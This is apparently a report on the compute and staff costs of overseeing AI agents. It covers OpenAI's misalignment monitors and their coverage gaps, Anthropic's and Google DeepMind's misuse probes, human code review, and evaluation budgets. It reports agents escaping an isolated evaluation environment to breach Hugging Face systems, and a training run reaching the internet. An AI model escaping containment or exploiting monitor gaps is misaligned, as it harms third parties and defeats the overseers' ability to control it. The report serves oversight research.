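If the two workloads used equal amounts of inference, the average would be about 12%. That average could shift if research plans changed, even if the monitors stayed the same. OpenAI's actual mix probably includes a lot of activity that skips the probes, since frontier RL runs use large amounts of inference. But the 20% estimate dates from August, when OpenAI described probes as the first stage for the whole system, so it may not apply to the October version.

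Monitoring overhead also excludes the resources used to contain agents and the time lost when work stops. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of workloads still had to be moved to more secure environments.

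### Coverage before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model left their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI reports that OpenAI was not running misalignment monitors in those evaluations.

In March, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described an OpenAI system that used the GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said it concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads. Leaving out other activity saved compute, though that may not have been the reason for doing so.

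METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks in July and August testing the version of the monitoring system that OpenAI had used until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, Diario TI reports. The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could redact what it considered confidential, and the testers did not evaluate later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

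OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring coverage several times. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes much of what was monitored in October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a broader description from November. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable GPT-6 Astra, serve as reference points for deciding what to monitor.

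| Date | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Before the July incident | Mainly internal deployments of frontier models and frontier RL runs |
| 18 August | All RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol; all Astra inference with tools |
| 29 October | All RL runs, evaluations and environments with tools for models at least as capable as Astra; most workloads for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking; all internal Codex traffic |
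| 18 November | Frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including all internal deployments with tools |

The external version of the system is more limited. According to Diario TI, it monitors tool use by models that cross the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It can pause a conversation and alert a business customer's security team, but it does not routinely refer cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers only one of the interfaces developers use to access the models. OpenAI's promises not to retain some customers' data can also limit how much context is available to the monitors.

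OpenAI tested the expanded internal system by running its new monitors on a replay of the behaviour it had recorded in July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. The company already knew what had happened in July when it strengthened its monitors, so the replay is a weaker test than an unfamiliar incident would be. It also does not show how many false alarms the same settings would produce in ordinary research.

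An early alert also helps only if a person or an automated system responds to it. Under the October paging rules, an alert raised late on a Friday about an evaluation might not reach anyone until Monday morning. An automatic pause would not depend on staff, but OpenAI has one only for some critical alerts.

A case from September provides better evidence, because the monitors were watching a live training run. A model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In frontier training, the monitors can page staff at any hour, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would respond elsewhere. One detection also doesn't show how many breaches the monitors miss. The Tribune reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it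 strengthened containment, and resumed on 1 October.

### Misuse filters at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has cut the extra compute needed for a different kind of monitor by more than 90%. Its constitutional classifiers are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The version it described in January 2025 used one language model to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as it was being written. Together they added 23.7% to inference compute. Anthropic put the figure for the successor, which it described in January 2026, at about 1%.

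The newer system saves compute mainly by running a lightweight check first. A probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. Because flagged exchanges go to the classifier instead of being refused immediately, Anthropic can accept many false alarms from the probe without blocking many harmless conversations. If the larger classifier used 25% as much compute as an exchange but saw only 3% of exchanges, it would add 0.75% to the total.

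If a filter covered all of the $2.38 billion of compute that Anthropic used to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, a 23.7% overhead would cost about $540 million more than a 1% overhead.

The second version's classifier also reads the prompt and answer together, whereas the earlier output classifier judged the answer separately. An answer that looks harmless alone can be dangerous in the context of the question. Reading more text takes more compute per check, but this is manageable for Anthropic because few exchanges need the full check.

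Google DeepMind published work in 2026 on similar probes for its Gemini models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new research, Anthropic's probes use all of a model's layers and cover both the prompt and the answer, while Google DeepMind's use a single middle layer and check only the prompt. Google DeepMind also worked on detecting cyberattacks, which is harder because legitimate security work can involve much the same requests. Known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions, still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tested.

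Google DeepMind found that probes which worked on short inputs often did badly on long ones, so it developed new designs to handle them. This problem is especially relevant to agents, which can produce far more text in one run than most people exchange with a chatbot. Google DeepMind also found that combining probes with a language-model classifier gave high accuracy while using little compute.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors do different jobs, so Anthropic's 1% doesn't show that OpenAI uses 20 times too much compute. A misuse filter has to decide whether an exchange contains dangerous content, and most of the evidence is in the exchange. An investigator has to establish whether an agent had permission to act, which can depend on the agent's instructions, the purpose of an evaluation, work the agent did hours earlier and records from other computers. An AI investigator may therefore have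 to search for evidence before it can make a judgment.

Most customers' conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a probe can clear nearly all of them. But RL runs and cybersecurity evaluations give agents difficult tasks in which legitimate actions may resemble an attack. A probe would probably clear a smaller share of these, leaving more for the compute-intensive stages. *AI Safety at the Frontier* also notes that both companies' filters address only misuse by people, not misalignment in the model.

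A fairer comparison would run both designs on the same agent transcripts and measure their compute at an equal detection rate. The Anthropic result still shows how much compute a lightweight first stage can save when it can clear most of the traffic. OpenAI does not get this saving on workloads that skip its probes.

### The monitorability tax

A developer can also make oversight easier by using more compute for the agent itself. Many monitors depend on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is being deceptive.

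The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found most of the frontier models it compared to be fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. The small model needed more inference compute overall, and OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax.

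The inference compute for a task is roughly proportional to the model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens it generates. To see where the extra compute goes, suppose two models perform equally well on a task and the same monitor reads everything they write.

| | Larger model, brief reasoning | Smaller model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 500 billion | 100 billion |
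| Tokens generated | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Agent's compute | 100 units | 160 units |
| Monitor's compute | 4 units | 32 units |
| Monitoring overhead | 4% | 20% |
| Total compute | 104 units | 192 units |

The monitorability tax is 60 units, the difference in the agents' own compute. The monitor also needs 28 more units because it has eight times as much text to read. Total compute rises by 85%, but the monitor accounts for less than a third of the increase. Monitoring overhead alone would therefore greatly understate the extra compute the developer used to make oversight easier.

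Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how much it improves monitoring and how much harm a missed case would do. A developer might use the smaller model, with more reasoning, for an agent that can change training code, and the larger model to answer routine questions. If the larger model were much better at the task, however, the comparison would no longer apply, because the smaller one might be unable to match it however long it reasoned.

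Using more compute can also improve monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor was better at overseeing a strong agent when it used more compute to analyse each case. Asking the agent follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning in its replies also improved monitorability. Each question requires more inference from the agent and gives the monitor more text to process. A developer could limit this extra compute by asking questions only in suspicious cases.

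The study found that RL did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale developers were then using. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* later quoted OpenAI as taking "very seriously" a decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. OpenAI has released many of the study's datasets and code so that other developers can measure their own models. It has also added results for several earlier models to their system cards, which describe each model's capabilities and risks.

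### What lowers and raises the overhead

Reusing computation can save far more than switching to a probe that needs less compute. Suppose an agent's run has 100 equal parts and a reviewer model rereads everything so far after each part. The reviewer processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 parts, or 5,050 in all. If it can store its calculations for text it has already read, it has to process only about 100. Storing them takes up memory on the chips but avoids most of the repeated work.

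A developer could instead check after every ten parts. Without any reuse, the reviewer would then process 550 parts, about a ninth as many as before. But an agent might finish nine more parts before anyone noticed a problem. OpenAI plans checks at most 30 minutes apart for frontier RL and Codex, which limits this delay and therefore how much compute it can save by checking less often.

More selective sampling can also reduce the compute that monitoring requires. OpenAI used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations, only from users whose settings allowed it, for those in which the user's mood had worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain problems with the model's behaviour, so a reviewer could find the same number of problems by reading about half as many conversations, although the search for mood changes also takes compute.

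OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a related method, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose the data most worth evaluating. This selection is useful for finding examples of problems, but estimating how often problems occur still requires a random sample.

Longer runs increase monitoring overhead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that models that work for long periods can solve difficult problems but also have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its earlier evaluations had missed and paused access.

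Investigating flags can take compute that grows faster than the compute used by the run. If flags occur at a constant rate, a run that is ten times as long produces ten times as many. If the investigator reads the agent's whole history for each flag, it also has about ten times as much to read each time. Investigation then takes about 100 times as much compute, while the run takes ten times as much, so investigation adds about ten times as much overhead relative to the run's compute. A developer can avoid part of this increase by grouping related flags or letting the investigator search the history instead of reading all of it.

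Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before producing each token of their chain of thought. The written reasoning becomes sparser and harder to interpret. A monitor then has less text to process, which could lower both the overhead and the detection rate. Lower overhead is an improvement only if the detection rate holds up, because restoring it might require the developer to ask more follow-up questions, send more cases to investigators or rely more on activations and outside logs.

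Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on the related models Terra and Luna. Part of the advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol. Without published figures for each monitor's detection rate and compute use, outsiders can't tell how much using more compute improves detection.

Monitoring more activity takes more compute in total, but overhead as a percentage of the monitored inference can rise or fall. It falls if OpenAI adds routine activity that probes can mostly clear, and rises if it adds complex agent runs that need frequent review. Efficiency improvements also have to keep up with growth in activity to stop the total from rising. If OpenAI cut its overhead from 20% to 10% while tripling the inference it monitored, it would still need 50% more compute for monitoring.

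## Where human review runs out

A developer can expand automated monitoring by buying more chips, but people still have to decide the cases that software refers to them. Most software teams also expect a person to read new code before it goes live. Code review leaves detailed records, so it provides much of the evidence on what happens when AI produces more work than people can check.

### More agent work than human work

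By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total hours people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff.

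OpenAI defines a workday as eight hours, so there were about 25 hours of agent activity for each day a person worked. Someone who spent the whole workday reviewing would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent activity, and someone who reviewed for one hour a day would have less than two and a half minutes. Running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to check, since an agent can write thousands of lines of code in an hour or spend that hour on one small fault.

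The same people also have to steer the agents. Over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the agents' output anyone read.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied review at a mid-sized software company during a similar expansion. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to that code. The company paid for AI coding tools with no limit on tokens. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

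The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that the tools multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Reviewers had to handle the full increase, whatever its cause.

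The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

Automated reviewers took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% by the end, and approved roughly half without comment throughout. The next table applies these shares to the growth in volume to show roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

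| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without commenting. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

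Review also became slower. He and his colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the delay came more from busy reviewers than from worse code. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some pull requests, so the slowdown was probably greater than 20% where people still did the reviewing.

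The company's records show no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

These measures can't establish that the lost human review was unnecessary. The stable merge rate is weak evidence because approval has become easier to get. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but total output rose faster, so reverts fell as a share of output. Developers revert code only when someone notices a problem, so counting reverts misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. It also misses code that works well but does something nobody authorised, which is a central concern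 when overseeing agents. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

### Review in open repositories

Public code shows some of the pattern seen at one company, whose unlimited AI budgets may make it unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, and it fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once.

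Some of that gap existed before the agents. Fleet operators had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, when the researchers could detect no AI-written pull requests. The general gap between AI and other pull requests also disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. People seem to be giving less attention to all code, including code that people wrote.

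*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests combining human and AI work were closed without explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If reviewers focused on the riskiest changes, those developers' work would presumably get more scrutiny than core members' work.

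### Errors that reviewers miss

Review rates don't measure how often reviewers find the errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of error-finding, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots.

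In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. These counts exclude runs that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Several participants found the traces long and repetitive.

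For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of trace summary by hand. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But they took nearly nine minutes per task with the checklist, and six and a half with the others. The study used a different set of tasks for each kind of summary, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

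In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and compared the new interface with the old one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was higher with the new one only because nobody using it rejected a correct answer.

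When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, down from 271, though in such a small sample the difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. An organisation that measured only review speed and reviewers' confidence would have judged the new interface a success, although participants found no more errors with it than with the old one.

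### Shortcuts, approval fatigue and automation bias

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at one company. The developers put effort into oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They relied mainly on reviewing the finished code.

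Many developers used shortcuts to keep review manageable. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed code and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and judging that they "looked legit".

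The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. But careful review was hard to sustain because an agent asked to fix one fault might also change code in several other places, so the developer had to read everything again. Several also found the code harder to understand because they had not written it.

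These interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks would probably make the shortcuts more tempting. Most participants worked at well-resourced companies, and the cost of tools and compute had little influence on how they oversaw agents. Time and attention limited their oversight, and a larger compute budget would not have removed that limit.

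Two problems can turn a review into a formality. Approval fatigue is the decline in care as people face one request after another. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Fewer requests should relieve fatigue, but automation bias can affect even the first review of the day. The developer working in an unfamiliar language was vulnerable to it no matter how few changes there were to review.

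Approval fatigue could explain why silent approvals doubled at the company in He and colleagues' study, but reviewers may also have read the changes carefully and had nothing to add. Similarly, a high approval rate may only mean that most requests deserve approval. Planting known errors among the requests, as the framework for multi-agent systems recommends, would show whether reviewers are still reading them.

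Reviewers can find it harder to stay attentive as AI makes fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them. If an agent's error rate fell by half while its reviewers went from missing 20% of errors to missing 40%, the same number of errors would get through.

### How much output needs a check

A tool can save reviewers time if it gives them a sound basis for skipping some of its output. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much they could skip in six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling account balances. Ahuja tested four AI models in three configurations on each task, for 72 combinations in all. Each combination was run three times, producing 5,093 scored pieces of output in total.

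In the plain configuration, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each answer, and in the third it then checked its own output. Reviewers would read the least confident answers first and stop at a threshold. Ahuja used half of the cases to choose a threshold meant to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output, then applied it to the other half. A company would do the same if it calibrated a tool in a pilot and then used it on new work.

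| Configuration | Output needing review | Estimate with hindsight | Stayed within the error limit | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 38% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Sources and confidence | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Sources, confidence and self-check | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

A person must review every answer from a plain tool because nothing in its output distinguishes safe answers from doubtful ones. Requiring the tool to give sources and state its confidence halved the review work, even though accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.8% compared with 96.2% for the plain tool. Adding a self-check reduced review a little further, but it nearly doubled the running time, and the tool exceeded the error limit slightly more often.

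The hindsight column shows how little reviewers would have needed to read if someone had chosen the threshold knowing where the errors were. Ahuja concludes that hindsight understates the burden by about 2.7 times, but that ratio holds only for the plain configuration. With sources and confidence, the real burden was about 1.2 times the hindsight estimate. With the self-check, it was lower than the estimate, probably because some thresholds let too many errors through.

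The 49% is a first estimate from one independent researcher. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. The stated confidence was a weak guide to correctness, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On summaries of real filings, it scored 0.52.

The calculation also seems to depend on reviewers catching every error in what they read. Suppose they missed 11 of every 24, as Grunde-McLaughlin's participants did on different tasks. At 94.8% accuracy, about 5.2% of the output contains errors. If errors in 1% of the output went unread, reviewers would see the other 4.2% and miss nearly half of it. Almost 3% of the output would then contain errors, nearly three times the rate the organisation planned for when it halved its review work.

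### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes systems for recruitment and credit scoring, for example, but not ordinary coding agents. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect and address anomalies
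- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The article does not require a person to read every output. An overseer could meet some of these demands by monitoring error rates, checking samples and keeping the power to stop the system. But someone has to investigate an anomaly before deciding whether to stop the system, and recognising a wrong output usually requires looking at the evidence behind it. A person with only a few seconds to consider each decision cannot reliably do either, even if they have the authority to reject it.

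Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. *Flow-by-Flow* similarly criticizes oversight rules in general for specifying what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with growing volume. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that time matters even for experienced professionals. When a promotion reduced the hours examiners had for each application but left their legal duty unchanged, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

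An overseer without enough time can also make accountability worse. *Flow-by-Flow* uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having real control over it. The organisation formally has human oversight and a named person responsible, but that person may approve whatever arrives, which may discourage anyone else from checking.

### Capping what enters review

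If reviewers can't keep up, an institution can limit how much reaches them. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes this for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit material and AI makes submissions easy to produce. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

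The proposal fixes the total time that reviewers spend in each period, for example 100 hours a week across an office. They take submissions in order, review each one to the required depth and carry unfinished work into the next week. The institution sets the limit by comparing past workloads with error rates and staying below the point where errors begin to rise. Reviewers never have to hurry, but the queue can grow.

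The institution therefore also has to control what enters the queue. Each verified person gets an allowance of submissions, and a score estimates how much work each submission will take:

score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a countable feature, such as the number of patent claims, divided by the median for past submissions in the same field. The weights w reflect how strongly each feature affects review time. With all weights at 1, an application with twice the median length, number of claims and number of references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and one at the median for all three scores 1. The score does not depend on the submission's content, because having AI judge the content could introduce errors and having people judge it would use up the time the system is meant to protect.

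Submissions above the threshold or the allowance can still enter, but the submitter must accept a burden. In the paper's example, a person with verified identity waits under supervision for each submission, so 1,000 copies would take 1,000 waits. With a base wait of two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold would take 16 hours. The author does not recommend this scheme as it stands, partly because it would be hard on disabled people and those in remote areas or poor countries, and offers it only to show that such a burden is possible.

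Milder limits already exist. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth, and in 2026 a large preprint server began limiting people to two submissions a month. Stronger limits can meet legal resistance. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

In simulations based entirely on assumed inputs, work exceeded review capacity in the fifth year if review was only strengthened, and in the eighth under the full proposal, a median delay of three years. If people learned to get around the score within about six years, the full proposal did better than strengthening review alone in fewer than half of the simulations.

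The cap greatly reduces throughput. In the median simulation with a cap, half of the demand in the tenth year still exceeded what reviewers could handle, and over 90% did after 20 years. The institution would have to delay or refuse that work. But without a cap, the excess was 82% in the tenth year, and reviewers would have approved or rejected much of it without proper scrutiny.

A company that runs its own agents can limit its review load more easily than a patent office can, because it can start fewer agents, but it would lose output. If the company in He and colleagues' study had kept the load per reviewer at its early 2025 level, its reviewers could have handled 1.5 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times. Developers would have had to delay or abandon about half of their pull requests. They might also have put more changes into each one, so a cap would need to limit review time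 as well as the number of pull requests.

### The case for AI-assisted review

Many engineers would regard the lost human review as wasteful. Much of a typical codebase carries little risk, and people were already approving half of all pull requests without comment before AI wrote most of them. If software can examine the routine changes, people can spend their time on the few that need judgment. On this view, the fall in human review from 89% to 68% may be a sensible reallocation of reviewers' time.

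Some of the evidence supports this. People at the company commented on more pull requests than before, and the records show no collapse in quality. In Ahuja's tests, reviewers could use stated confidence to skip about half of the output and usually stay within the error limit. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had agents diagram how data moved through a large change, which made it easier to see whether the main parts were in place.

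The argument depends on AI directing people to the right cases, and the evidence for that is weaker. He and colleagues did not measure how many defects the automated reviewers caught, or whether the changes people commented on were the riskiest. They recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. Without such a policy, whether a person reviews a change may depend on how busy everyone is when it arrives.

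*Flow-by-Flow* raises two further objections. The first is that failures still increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. For example, 3.1 times the output at half the error rate produces 55% more errors. The second is that someone has to verify an AI reviewer before an accountable person can rely on it, so AI review still requires human work.

Random sampling partly answers the second objection, because people can test an AI reviewer without repeating all its work. If they check 300 of its approvals at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approvals are bad, provided that they can recognise a bad change. They need 300 checks whether it approved 10,000 changes or ten million. This makes AI-assisted review practical where an organisation can tolerate occasional errors and repair them later.

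Rare but serious failures are much harder to rule out than common ones. If people check 300 randomly chosen approved changes and find no problems, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one approval in 100 is bad. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is bad, they would have to check about 30,000 changes and find no problems. At 30 minutes each, the 300 checks take 150 hours, and the 30,000 take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's work.

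## What it costs to test a frontier model

Software can score most tests, so an evaluation can include far more cases than a human reviewer could read. But each case requires a run of the model, and one run of an agent on a long task can cost hundreds of dollars. Testers therefore have to decide how many tasks to use, how often to repeat them and how long to let the model work.

### The parts of the bill

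A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare models. The cost of running one is roughly:

total = tasks × runs per task × (inference + environment + grading) + set-up + human baselines

The environment is the software and hardware an agent works in, such as an isolated computer with a code repository on it. Human baselines measure how well or how fast people do the same tasks. Testers repeat tasks because a model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time.

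Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000. The 21,730 runs averaged less than $2 each, but prices varied widely. A million output tokens cost $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash and $75 from Claude Opus 4.1. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses later data from the same leaderboard, puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of its benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that a team improving an agent tests it again after every change, so a few hundred dollars per pass can add up to a substantial sum over dozens of passes.

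The cost of the test environment depends on the task. In *Video2World* (2026), nine coding agents each built interactive simulations from 222 videos. Inference cost about $9,700, and checking the agents' work took 286 hours on a graphics processor, which would add less than $600 even at $2 an hour. In *ResearchGym* (2026), where agents carry out AI research, one pass through the benchmark can cost over $300 for inference and another $360 for the processor that runs the agents' experiments.

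Set-up mostly takes staff time. Getting a single benchmark to work could take someone a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it. Staff also do elicitation, which means improving a model's tools and instructions until it performs as well as it can. When METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it spent about one workday on elicitation for each, and it warned that the models might have performed much better with other tools.

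Grading by experts can cost more than inference. If a specialist charges $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes per answer, grading 100 answers costs $5,000. Some testers pay for expertise once and reuse it. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to grade answers on a medical benchmark against criteria that doctors had written.

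Mathematicians don't have to grade a proof by hand if the model writes it in Lean, but this moves some of the work to the model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that accepts only Lean proofs. For another Erdős problem, a proof that took 18 pages in ordinary prose became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet formalised.

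Human baselines require paying people to take the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* promised each participant $150 for a 4.5-hour mathematics contest and offered a prize pool of $10,000. With 40 participants, that would come to $16,000, not counting the organisers' time.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines the cost of running benchmarks in science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year.

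The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of reaching the best score rises, because the cost of a run is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the best run costs ten times as much as before. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a benchmark for $100. A year later, a smaller model might score 60% for $15, while the new best model scores 80% for $600.

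Safety testers usually pay the rising price because the newest model most needs testing. The falling price also matters to them because it determines how soon a dangerous capability becomes affordable. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, something that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

These rates are rough. The samples of record-setting models contain only five to seven per benchmark, and the software-engineering data are consistent with no fall in the cost of a given score. Gundlach and colleagues also left out newer benchmarks for agents, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

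### How small budgets hide capabilities

Testers usually limit the tokens, money or time a model can use on a task, so a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it ran out of budget.

In the official run of Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, each model had one attempt per problem and had to stop after $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied the agent's set-up. Astra solved three more problems, and its four successful attempts at them cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the official $300 limit.

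The price of the successful attempts alone greatly understates what it cost to find those solutions. Astra's official run cost roughly $20,000, and all its attempts together cost over $220,000, including 172 attempts on problems it never solved. That is about $44,000 per solved problem, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384.

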